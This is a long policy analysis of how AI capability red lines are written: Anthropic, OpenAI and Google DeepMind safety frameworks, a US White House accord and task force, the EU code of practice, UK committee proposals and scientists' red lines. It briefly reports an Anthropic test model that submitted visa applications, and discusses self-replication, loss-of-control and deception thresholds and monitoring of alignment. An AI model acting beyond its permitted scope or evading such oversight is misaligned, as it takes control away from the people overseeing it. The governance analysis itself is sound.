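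In the same revision, Anthropic stopped requiring stronger safeguards when a model could copy itself and keep itself running. It had concluded that the level of this ability it first chose as a threshold was not dangerous enough to need them, so reaching that level now led only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic also added a threshold for AI that significantly advances AI development.

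Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short during the first year. It completed one set of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much less safe, but concluded that it needed to track compliance better and make the policy more flexible.

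In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic explained that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a technique for bypassing the safeguards than through theft. The explanation is reasonable, but a company that writes its own standard can always change it in this way just before having to meet it.

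The biological thresholds have also changed. In 2025, Anthropic's lower threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Version 3.4 covers only chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". The upper threshold no longer refers to state programmes. Anthropic rewrote it in May 2026 to track the danger more closely, adding the test about scarce specialists.

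Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for automated research. On 10 February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but wrote that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that the decision required more subjective judgment than it liked. It replaced the whole policy two weeks later, clarified the new threshold in April and revised it again in July. The July change covers cases where AI greatly speeds up research while something else, such as a shortage of computing power, slows it down. If overall progress stays level, Anthropic does not regard the second part of the threshold as crossed, since the two effects might continue to cancel out. AI could therefore be responsible for most of the progress at a company without crossing that part of the threshold. The first part, about replacing the entire research staff,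 would still apply.

OpenAI made its main changes in April 2025. It removed the "low" and "medium" levels, which it said had played no part in its work, and moved nuclear and radiological dangers to a list of subjects for further research. It also stopped setting thresholds for persuasion, which Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported as the company no longer seeing mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions, and that it would continue to address political manipulation through its usage rules and investigations. Google DeepMind, by contrast, covered harmful manipulation in its September 2025 framework.

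*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, judged the new version clearly better than the old one but still "totally inadequate", especially on models that pursue goals of their own. The old framework had one sentence on that danger, while the new one covers it prominently, even for models used only inside the company. But OpenAI generally did not state how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked, so the post concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment.

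OpenAI wrote in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached a Critical level. It was still rewriting the document, most of which dated back to 2023, when Axios published *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI placed Astra at that level.

Google DeepMind's revisions have attracted less attention. For version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest handling. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas and raised one of its security standards. The outside analysis of version 3.1 describes both changes as improvements and notes that it was the only version the company published without a press release.

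### Version 3.0 and the problem of rivals

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy restricted the company regardless of what anyone else did. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could deploy or even store a model that had passed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place and checking whether the model needed stronger ones. The company summed this up in 2024 as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

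In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as the product of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The main argument, made in the policy itself, is that the danger to society depends on all developers collectively. If one paused while the others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

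Anthropic also found fixed lists of controls too rigid for abilities that no model has yet. Instead of listing controls, it now describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make about safety.

Anthropic replaced the old condition with promises that depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If one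 competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay development or release.

These promises don't cover the case that worried Anthropic. Suppose that Anthropic and one rival are both close to automating their research, and neither can see how good the other's safeguards are. Anthropic then has neither clear evidence that it is ahead nor strong evidence that the rival is safe, so neither promise to delay applies. If the rival had copied the policy, both companies could follow it exactly and keep going, even though each would prefer to stop. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to rely on its best judgment.

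Another objection is that the promises to delay do not cover a model that crosses only a biological threshold. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead, and it has a commercial reason to see competitors close behind. In 2025, Newman and colleagues described thresholds as one of the only mechanisms by which companies might be willing to refuse a release. Version 3.0 removed much of that function for Anthropic. Koessler and colleagues' warning about companies that measure themselves against reckless rivals also applies.

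The policy does require Anthropic to explain itself more fully than before. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and say when it considers a risk significant in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small compared with other companies'. If the decision to go ahead rests largely on what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. When the industry-wide risk is high, the report must also compare Anthropic with those competitors. The company can still pause for any reason, as it made explicit in April 2026, and the delay it announced in November shows that it is sometimes willing to. But outsiders can no longer point to a threshold at which Anthropic has promised to stop.

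OpenAI's 2025 clause on rivals is narrower. Before lowering any safeguard, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has gone ahead without comparable protection. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only when it has good evidence about its competitors, whereas OpenAI's requirements stay in force until it has such evidence. OpenAI's wording is therefore stricter when nobody knows what the other companies are doing, which is probably the usual situation. But OpenAI itself does the confirming and judges whether the change would meaningfully increase the overall risk.

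Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties, rather than the companies themselves, governed all the relevant developers. The third parties would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough. Where national regulators take on that role, Anthropic wants countries to agree on standards of evidence so that they do not compete by lowering them.

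## What part do companies have in the US government's standards?

The US government has so far left most of the drafting to the companies. Its main agreement with them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, commits six firms to control and audit their own models, using standards they are to write themselves. Officials choose which models qualify for a separate government review before release, but they keep the criteria secret, and companies submit models voluntarily.

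### The Accord of 29 September

President Trump and the leaders of the six companies signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now the two terms mean the same thing, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The Accord therefore covers today's frontier models as well as any future system more intelligent than people.

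Each company accepts four "layers of controls and audits", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The company must monitor "the capabilities and alignment of its models" during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure the models do not hack into other systems. (Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends.) An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement.

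The Accord lists areas of danger but doesn't name a capability level in any of them, so a company can comply with a model of any ability as long as it monitors those areas. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends, so a weak control that works as designed would pass.

The companies get their drafting role from another part of the text, where they agree to meet and "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems". If the signatories ever adopt a common red line, it will probably come from these meetings. The membership is slightly odd for that purpose, because Nvidia, whose own safety policy has no capability thresholds, is taking part, while Microsoft, whose policy does, is not. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting without signing, as did Amazon's founder,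 Jeff Bezos, and the heads of AMD and Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Even so, the Accord recommends its four layers to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models".

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start". On 30 November he welcomed it again but argued that even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, the Greek site InfoCom reported in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

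### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a federal task force on AI, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The task force is to coordinate federal efforts so that the United States keeps its lead in AI, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz. That aim could conflict with setting limits, because a red line that delays an American model may also shorten the lead.

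Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that four officials lead the Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the chair, and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is a vice chair. The other two are Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the Accord. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards).

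The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. That began a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, in which it is supposed to settle how the government should handle AI. The Force also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and research with both peaceful and harmful uses, and "model control and accountability". The advisers could use it to recommend government thresholds, but officials have announced only a report on risks. According to the White House, the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

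David Sacks, who opposes government approval of AI models, co-chairs the president's science and technology council, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. If the council writes the report, he will be in a strong position to influence it.

The week the Force adopted its charter, its leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents or "inadequate corrective action". But the Force has no new rules to back up the warning. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

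By 4 December, neither the administration nor the companies had published a capability red line under the Accord, a draft of one, or a list of the people writing one. The Accord's working group is the closest publicly known body to a drafting committee, and both of its named leaders are officials.

### The deadlines of 3 December

On 3 December, members of the Force met representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, to discuss how to put the Accord into practice. The White House issued a statement afterwards that set two deadlines. CNA and the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), both quote the statement.

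| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. Announce a "roadmap and timeline" for internal technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place. Aim to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance with the Accord |

Some of the companies' promises are firmer than others. They "committed" to the minimum standards, but said only that they "will aim" to hold the board review. Although they had already committed to the technical controls in September, they must still produce a plan for them by the end of December.

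The timing is also awkward. Each company is to hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditor may at first have little to check the company against. The standards are due 12 days before the Force's 120 days end, so the government will settle its position just after the companies settle theirs.

The passages that CNA and Sputnik quote don't specify who will write the "minimum internal standards". "Minimum" suggests a common floor, which the six companies could agree on when they meet, but "internal" suggests that each company writes its own, in which case the standards could vary as much as the existing safety frameworks do. On either reading, the companies write the standards, and none of the quoted commitments requires them to publish the result or get an official to approve it.

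None of those commitments names a capability level either. The planned technical controls are to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", including cybersecurity and biosecurity, so that models do not enter systems in unexpected ways. The Accord had mentioned capabilities as well as alignment. The omission of capabilities from the December wording may be loose drafting rather than a deliberate change. But a company could meet that wording with software that detects when a model breaks into a network, without measuring how much the same model could help a human attacker, and a capability red line needs that measurement.

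The meeting also dealt with Anthropic's disclosure, three days earlier, that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Ya Libnan recounts that experts noted the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but that cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. At the meeting, officials and companies together repeated the government's assessment that such discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may well be right, but Anthropic took part in a public judgment about how dangerous its own models' discovery was.

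### What a company risks by breaking its word

The Accord is not legally enforceable, so any penalty would have to come from some other law. Arnold & Porter say regulators or private parties could accuse a company of unfair or deceptive practices. They say the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, could also act against a public company if its departure from a public commitment amounted to a material misrepresentation (a false statement that matters to investors). The SEC option may not apply to OpenAI, which in September postponed its plans to list on the stock market.

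Both routes require someone to show that a company broke a promise. That would be fairly simple if the company had promised to hold back any model that completes a named hacking test, but much harder if it had promised "robust" controls. The companies' lawyers therefore have a reason to keep precise thresholds out of the standards.

Even vague standards can have legal effects later. Arnold & Porter expect that customers may write them into contracts, and that courts and insurers may come to treat them as a measure of reasonable care. Legislators and agencies often base new rules on what an industry already does, and the Accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The standards six companies write by the end of January could become the starting point for rules that bind their competitors.

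### The review with secret thresholds

Before the Accord, the government intervened case by case. In June, an export control order blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, which led the company to disable them temporarily. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, a July Bloomberg story by Eastland and Cook, reports that both companies called the demands excessive. The companies then had a strong interest in a more predictable procedure.

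In June, Trump ordered officials to create voluntary standards, and on 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to them at the White House. The most detailed account is Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. A developer may give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency that intercepts communications, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Trump's order allows the government to classify the tests behind that decision.

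This is the closest the federal government has come to a capability threshold of its own, and outsiders cannot read it. To be covered, a model must reportedly be closed (its weights kept private), have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the White House briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The review appears to exclude models with published weights, including the Chinese models that most worry US officials.

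The government reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible. That gives it a realistic product to test, but by then the developer may have been using the model internally for some time. During the review, the company's employees would have only limited access, a stricter rule on internal use than most governance proposals contain.

Critics object mainly to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit, said that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of R Street, another policy organisation, criticised the review itself as a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. There is a case for keeping some details of a test for weapons knowledge secret, because publishing them could help attackers, as well as developers who want to train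 a model to pass. The case is weaker for the level at which the government would be concerned, and for the names of the "trusted partners" who get early access to the models, which the government is also keeping private.

The Commerce Department also has a centre that tests frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, describes frontier developers as the centre's partners and counts secure computing and classified intelligence among the government's advantages over any company.

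Those advantages make the government a useful tester, but they do not give the Commerce centre authority to decide which models are dangerous. Under the August arrangement, officials from several parts of the administration do the review, and an intelligence chief decides what it covers. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsored a frontier AI bill, argued that such oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

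### A self-regulator for AI

Several of the companies would prefer a permanent body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, and the SEC has to approve its rules. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an equivalent for AI in mid-July. Nadella, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised his recommendations. The Moroccan outlet Le360 reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* that the three companies were working on the idea together by September.

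Under Hassabis's plan, AI companies would pay for the organisation. Independent experts would sit on its board, along with representatives of developers who publish their models. The most advanced companies would have to submit new models for a review focused on security before selling them. Hassabis also suggested that the organisation could start a coordinated slowdown of AI development if necessary.

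The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, helped develop a similar plan inside the administration. Its regulator would report to the SEC, and Eastland and Cook write that it would give the AI industry and Wall Street a larger part in setting safety standards together. Banks have reason to want a say because they are worried about AI-assisted hacking. They would partly counterbalance the developers, at least on cyber thresholds, since they bear some of the losses when those are too lax. They have much less at stake in biological thresholds.

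The organisation would need a law behind it, whoever wrote the rules. Le360 explains that without one, the companies could be accused of running a cartel. Competitors that agree to hold back products may be breaking competition law, even if their motive is safety. The same concern could apply to the Accord meetings. A shared red line might keep products off the market, unlike a shared standard for auditing controls, so the companies may find it legally safer to agree on procedures than on thresholds.

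The plan has critics on opposite sides. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, said a small group of AI companies should not define the rules for everybody. Sacks thinks the companies would have too little independence from the state. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article sympathetic to him, quotes remarks he made in August, when he called the "self" in self-regulation "a total fig leaf" for a new agency that would report to the government and approve models before release. He predicted long queues, like those at American driving-licence offices, and thought the delays would help China. He also expects the rules to favour large firms that can afford them, which he calls regulatory capture.

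Gomez and Sacks could each be right about a different part of the design. If the large developers wrote the thresholds and a federal agency merely approved them, smaller firms would face compulsory rules written by their competitors. If the agency could reject a threshold as too weak, as the SEC can reject a FINRA rule, the developers would have less control, but the system would involve more of the government approval that Sacks opposes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that design choices like these would determine whether such a regulator worked.

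As of October, Clayton might still permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. With his permission, they could start drafting standards, but FINRA gets its authority from federal law, and Congress had passed no such law for AI as of early December.

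## How is the drafting divided in the EU, the UK and international efforts?

Unlike the United States, the European Union backs its standards for frontier models with a law, the AI Act. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce the dangers of their most capable models, but it sets no capability thresholds. Independent experts wrote a code of practice to fill in the details, and it leaves each company to set its own thresholds. In the UK, MPs want ministers to set the thresholds, but no law allows ministers to enforce them. Scientists and campaigners have written the strictest international red lines, but these are not binding.

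### The EU's code of practice

Article 56 of the AI Act makes the European Commission's AI Office responsible for getting the code written. The office may invite all providers of general-purpose models to help draft it, while civil society groups, academics and independent experts "may support the process". The Act therefore gives the companies a clearer role in the drafting than anyone else outside government.

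The AI Office nevertheless gave the drafting to thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, rather than to the companies. It divided them among four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to identify and assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should govern it internally. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the process in September 2024. They could comment in writing on three drafts, and the chairs finished the code in July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline.

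Providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that this gave the big AI companies privileged access while civil society had far fewer chances to discuss the text. The AI Office had justified the workshops by saying that providers are the code's main addressees, and it promised the other participants minutes. This justification is partly reasonable, since the chairs needed to know whether a company could carry out the tests they were describing. But the other participants could read the minutes only after a meeting, too late to challenge a company's claims during it.

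The code's safety and security chapter requires every signatory to address four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, the signatory must define its own measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and explain which tiers it considers acceptable. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable under these criteria. Two signatories could therefore set different biological thresholds and both comply, provided that each could justify its choice.

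OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code, so in Europe its fixed list of dangers requires them to define tiers for those their own policies leave out: persuasion for OpenAI and cyberattacks for Anthropic.

Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, but they do not need the Commission to approve a tier before they release a model. The Commission's powers apply mostly after release. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the developer withdraw or recall it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

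These powers come from the Act rather than the code, which is voluntary. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. The Commission could in effect reject a signatory's threshold by finding that the company had failed to assess or reduce a risk properly. It would have to make that case model by model, because neither the Act nor the code contains a common capability level.

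Developers can also help write the terms of enforcement. Before ordering a measure, the Commission may open a dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can accept them, make them binding on that developer and close the matter.

### The British committees and the power to stop

The British Parliament has come closest to saying outright that companies should not set the limits. The main text is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, which eleven MPs from three parties published on 18 November 2026. They write that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". This answers Gantt's objection in the American dispute that voters cannot remove a company's leaders.

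The companies took part in the UK inquiry as witnesses. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the MPs first heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. They immediately put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. They heard officials and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, last. This order let the companies answer their critics' evidence in public, an exchange that the EU's provider workshops did not offer.

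The developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But the evidence showed that they apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee's list of ten gaps in British safeguards begins with the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk.

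Under the committee's proposal, ministers would decide what risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the result. The MPs want the regulator to be separate from AISI. This makes practical sense because AISI has no legal right to test a model and depends on companies letting it in, and a developer may be less open with a tester that can also shut its product down. The committee would reduce AISI's dependence on companies by giving evaluators a statutory right of access.

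The regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. Developers would have to provide evidence for their safety claims, and a material change in a model's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. The committee also wants the public to know who sets each limit, on what evidence, and how someone can challenge it. Both companies that find a limit too strict and campaign groups that find it too lax could presumably challenge it.

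The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms develop most of the strongest models, outside British jurisdiction. A UK regulator could keep a model off the British market, but an order to pause training would mainly affect work done in the UK, such as Google DeepMind's. The regulator could do even less about a model whose weights are already public, since nobody can reliably recall the copies. The MPs therefore treat irreversible releases as a separate gap that needs stronger safeguards before release.

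None of this is law. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, but only the government can realistically get one passed. A second committee, made up of MPs and members of the House of Lords, had already asked for legislation in September. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) says that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

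The Joint Committee on Human Rights would go further on prohibitions. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* lists a ban on developing very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work). A public consultation would settle the details, which would let people outside government and industry influence the wording but also give well-funded companies another opportunity to comment.

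### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, took the question to the G20, the group of large economies that the UK will chair in 2027. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, with four guardrails. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets them out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
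- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can trust that AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham described this as drawing "a line in the sand", but the guardrails are aims and not yet red lines, because they include no level of ability, test or consequence. The first is the closest to a red line, but to make it one, someone would have to decide what counts as stepping in. An engineer who can switch off a server has some control over a model, but perhaps not enough if the model has already copied itself elsewhere.

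Two days before announcing the plan, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, now chair of Google DeepMind, and he planned to speak to OpenAI's Sam Altman in the following days. He asked Amodei and Hassabis what their research was showing, how worried they were about the pace of progress, and what governments should do. The published account does not include their recommendations or indicate whether the guardrails reflect them.

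Burnham also read a committee of senior MPs a letter from AISI. He spoke of the world approaching "a dangerous tipping point". AISI was more cautious. It believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but described itself as "highly uncertain", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. It was also unsure whether AI would ever build more capable AI without human involvement. A politician may reasonably act on an uncertain warning, but a red line based on self-improving AI would need a clearer account of what evidence would show that the tipping point was near.

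AISI is supposed to provide the more precise wording. It is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, but had not done so when IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reported on the plan. The prime minister has asked companies to work with AISI on the standards, so a government institute will apparently write them with developers' help. He has not said whether companies will help write the draft or only comment on a finished one, or whether anyone else will see it first.

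AISI is better placed than most governments' testers to write its own text. Its budget is about eight times its American counterpart's, which is roughly $10 million a year, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. The latest British budget added £500 million for several purposes, including testing frontier AI. But funding does not give AISI a right to see a model, and a developer unhappy with a proposed standard could still withhold access.

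Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, claims that the prime minister adopted many of the principles in the committee's report. Byrne chairs the committee, so he has an interest in the claim, but the guardrails on incident reporting and independent checks match its recommendations. However, Burnham's announcement on 30 November did not include a regulator that could halt training or release. The law he promised that day is a cybersecurity bill for essential services, data centres and IT providers. The committee had warned ministers not to let pursuing an international agreement delay safeguards at home.

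International agreement may take a long time. Burnham hopes to have the compact signed at the Manchester summit on 27–28 November 2027, but G20 agreements are political commitments rather than law. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the UK needs the support of both the United States and China. Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The US and China could still accept a compact as general as the four guardrails, though they would find it much harder to accept one with rules for when their companies must stop.

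### Red lines from scientists and campaigners

Scientists had already tried to write specific lines in March 2024, when Western and Chinese researchers met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The resulting *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five. Under the first, a system must not be capable of replicating or upgrading itself unless people explicitly approve and help. No system should unduly increase its own power and influence, or substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. No system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. Under the fifth, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four.

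The wording of a red line can affect whether safeguards count. The cyber line covers what a system is "able" to do, so a capable model would cross it even with good safeguards. The weapons line covers what a system does for people, so a developer could argue that a model with reliable safeguards gives weapon designers no help. Given its hacking ability, OpenAI's Astra would probably be over or close to the cyber line, even with the safeguards that OpenAI's own policy requires for release.

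The scientists wrote the lines, and developers would have to prove that their systems do not cross them. IDAIS suggests rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD site, concludes that developers of many current systems probably could not prove that those systems will not cross a given line. Developers cannot trace why a model gives a particular answer, and attackers keep finding ways around its refusals. A government that adopted the Beijing lines would then have to ban those systems or accept weaker evidence. Accepting weaker evidence would make the choice of tests as important as the wording of the line, and developers would regain some of their influence.

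To enforce the lines, the scientists also proposed that governments register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. A country could sell AI on global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met the common standard. This would discourage countries from using lax rules to attract developers. It would also require the major powers to accept outside auditors, and the statement is not binding on any government.

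The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to agree on clear, verifiable red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society (a nonprofit that works on AI governance) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley led the campaign. It gives examples of red lines on its website but endorses none of them, and leaves the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

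The call's vagueness helped it attract support. By July 2026 more than 300 prominent people and more than 90 organisations had signed it. The individual signatories included 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The organisers avoided the word "extinction" because they expected it to put off most of the heads of state and organisations, and the call refers instead to losing meaningful human control.

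Signatories from the leading developers also include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer; and Ian Goodfellow, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind. They signed as individuals, and the list of organisations includes the Chinese developer Z.ai but none of their employers. Their signatures show that senior staff support the idea, but don't commit the companies to a limit, especially since the call doesn't specify any.

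The call would still give company policies a role, because it asks governments to build on and enforce existing voluntary commitments so that all advanced developers answer to shared thresholds. Governments would probably start from the developers' own wording and make it stricter and more uniform. One of the campaign's examples already resembles company practice, because it would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that can attack critical infrastructure but still permit a controlled release to selected customers. The Beijing cyber red line has no such exception.

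Governments are about to miss the campaign's deadline of the end of 2026. With less than five weeks left, Burnham was still urging countries to come together, and his own target date is eleven months later. Byrne's House of Commons committee was only beginning to collect evidence on a possible global convention.

### What the Athens Roundtable added

The Future Society tried to make the red lines more specific at the Athens Roundtable, which it held in London in December 2025. Experts from 16 countries, including people from frontier AI companies, governments, universities and civil society, spoke at the closed session on condition that their remarks would not be attributed. The Future Society transcribed and anonymised the discussion and wrote the summary, so readers cannot tell whether a company representative proposed or opposed a particular line. The summary covers seven areas, and The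 Future Society cautions in it that the red lines had notable support but not full consensus.

The participants drafted some red lines that no leading company has adopted as a general limit. One would ban systems from updating their own weights in real time, to prevent abilities from changing faster than people can monitor them. Another would keep advanced models away from large financial and cloud-computing services, so that they could not acquire resources on their own. Both concern what a developer lets a system do, so they are easier to check than an estimate of danger. The participants still worried that any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary, because AI already helps to improve other AI, and that a capable model might persuade a person to obtain resources for it.

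The summary contains two rather different recommendations about who should write the thresholds. One is to hold companies to their own safety policies, with regulators mainly measuring compliance. This would be quick because the policies already exist, but the company would still write the limits and could loosen one before reaching it. To guard against such changes, the participants proposed that developers make tamper-proof commitments before release, leaving a record that nobody could quietly alter.

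Under the other proposal, governments would set the acceptable levels of risk, and licensed private bodies would work out the technical criteria and check models against them. A developer whose model failed could lose its licence to operate. The two proposals could work in sequence, with company policies binding until a government has the staff and knowledge to replace them.

Participants broadly agreed not to wait for a global treaty. They preferred smaller steps, such as writing red lines into government purchasing contracts and drafting model laws for countries to adapt. For weapons, several wanted to extend existing treaties through court rulings, because those treaties already prohibit the underlying conduct. However, the Biological Weapons Convention is a mixed precedent because it has no verification system and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing.

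The table compares these efforts as they stood on 4 December 2026.

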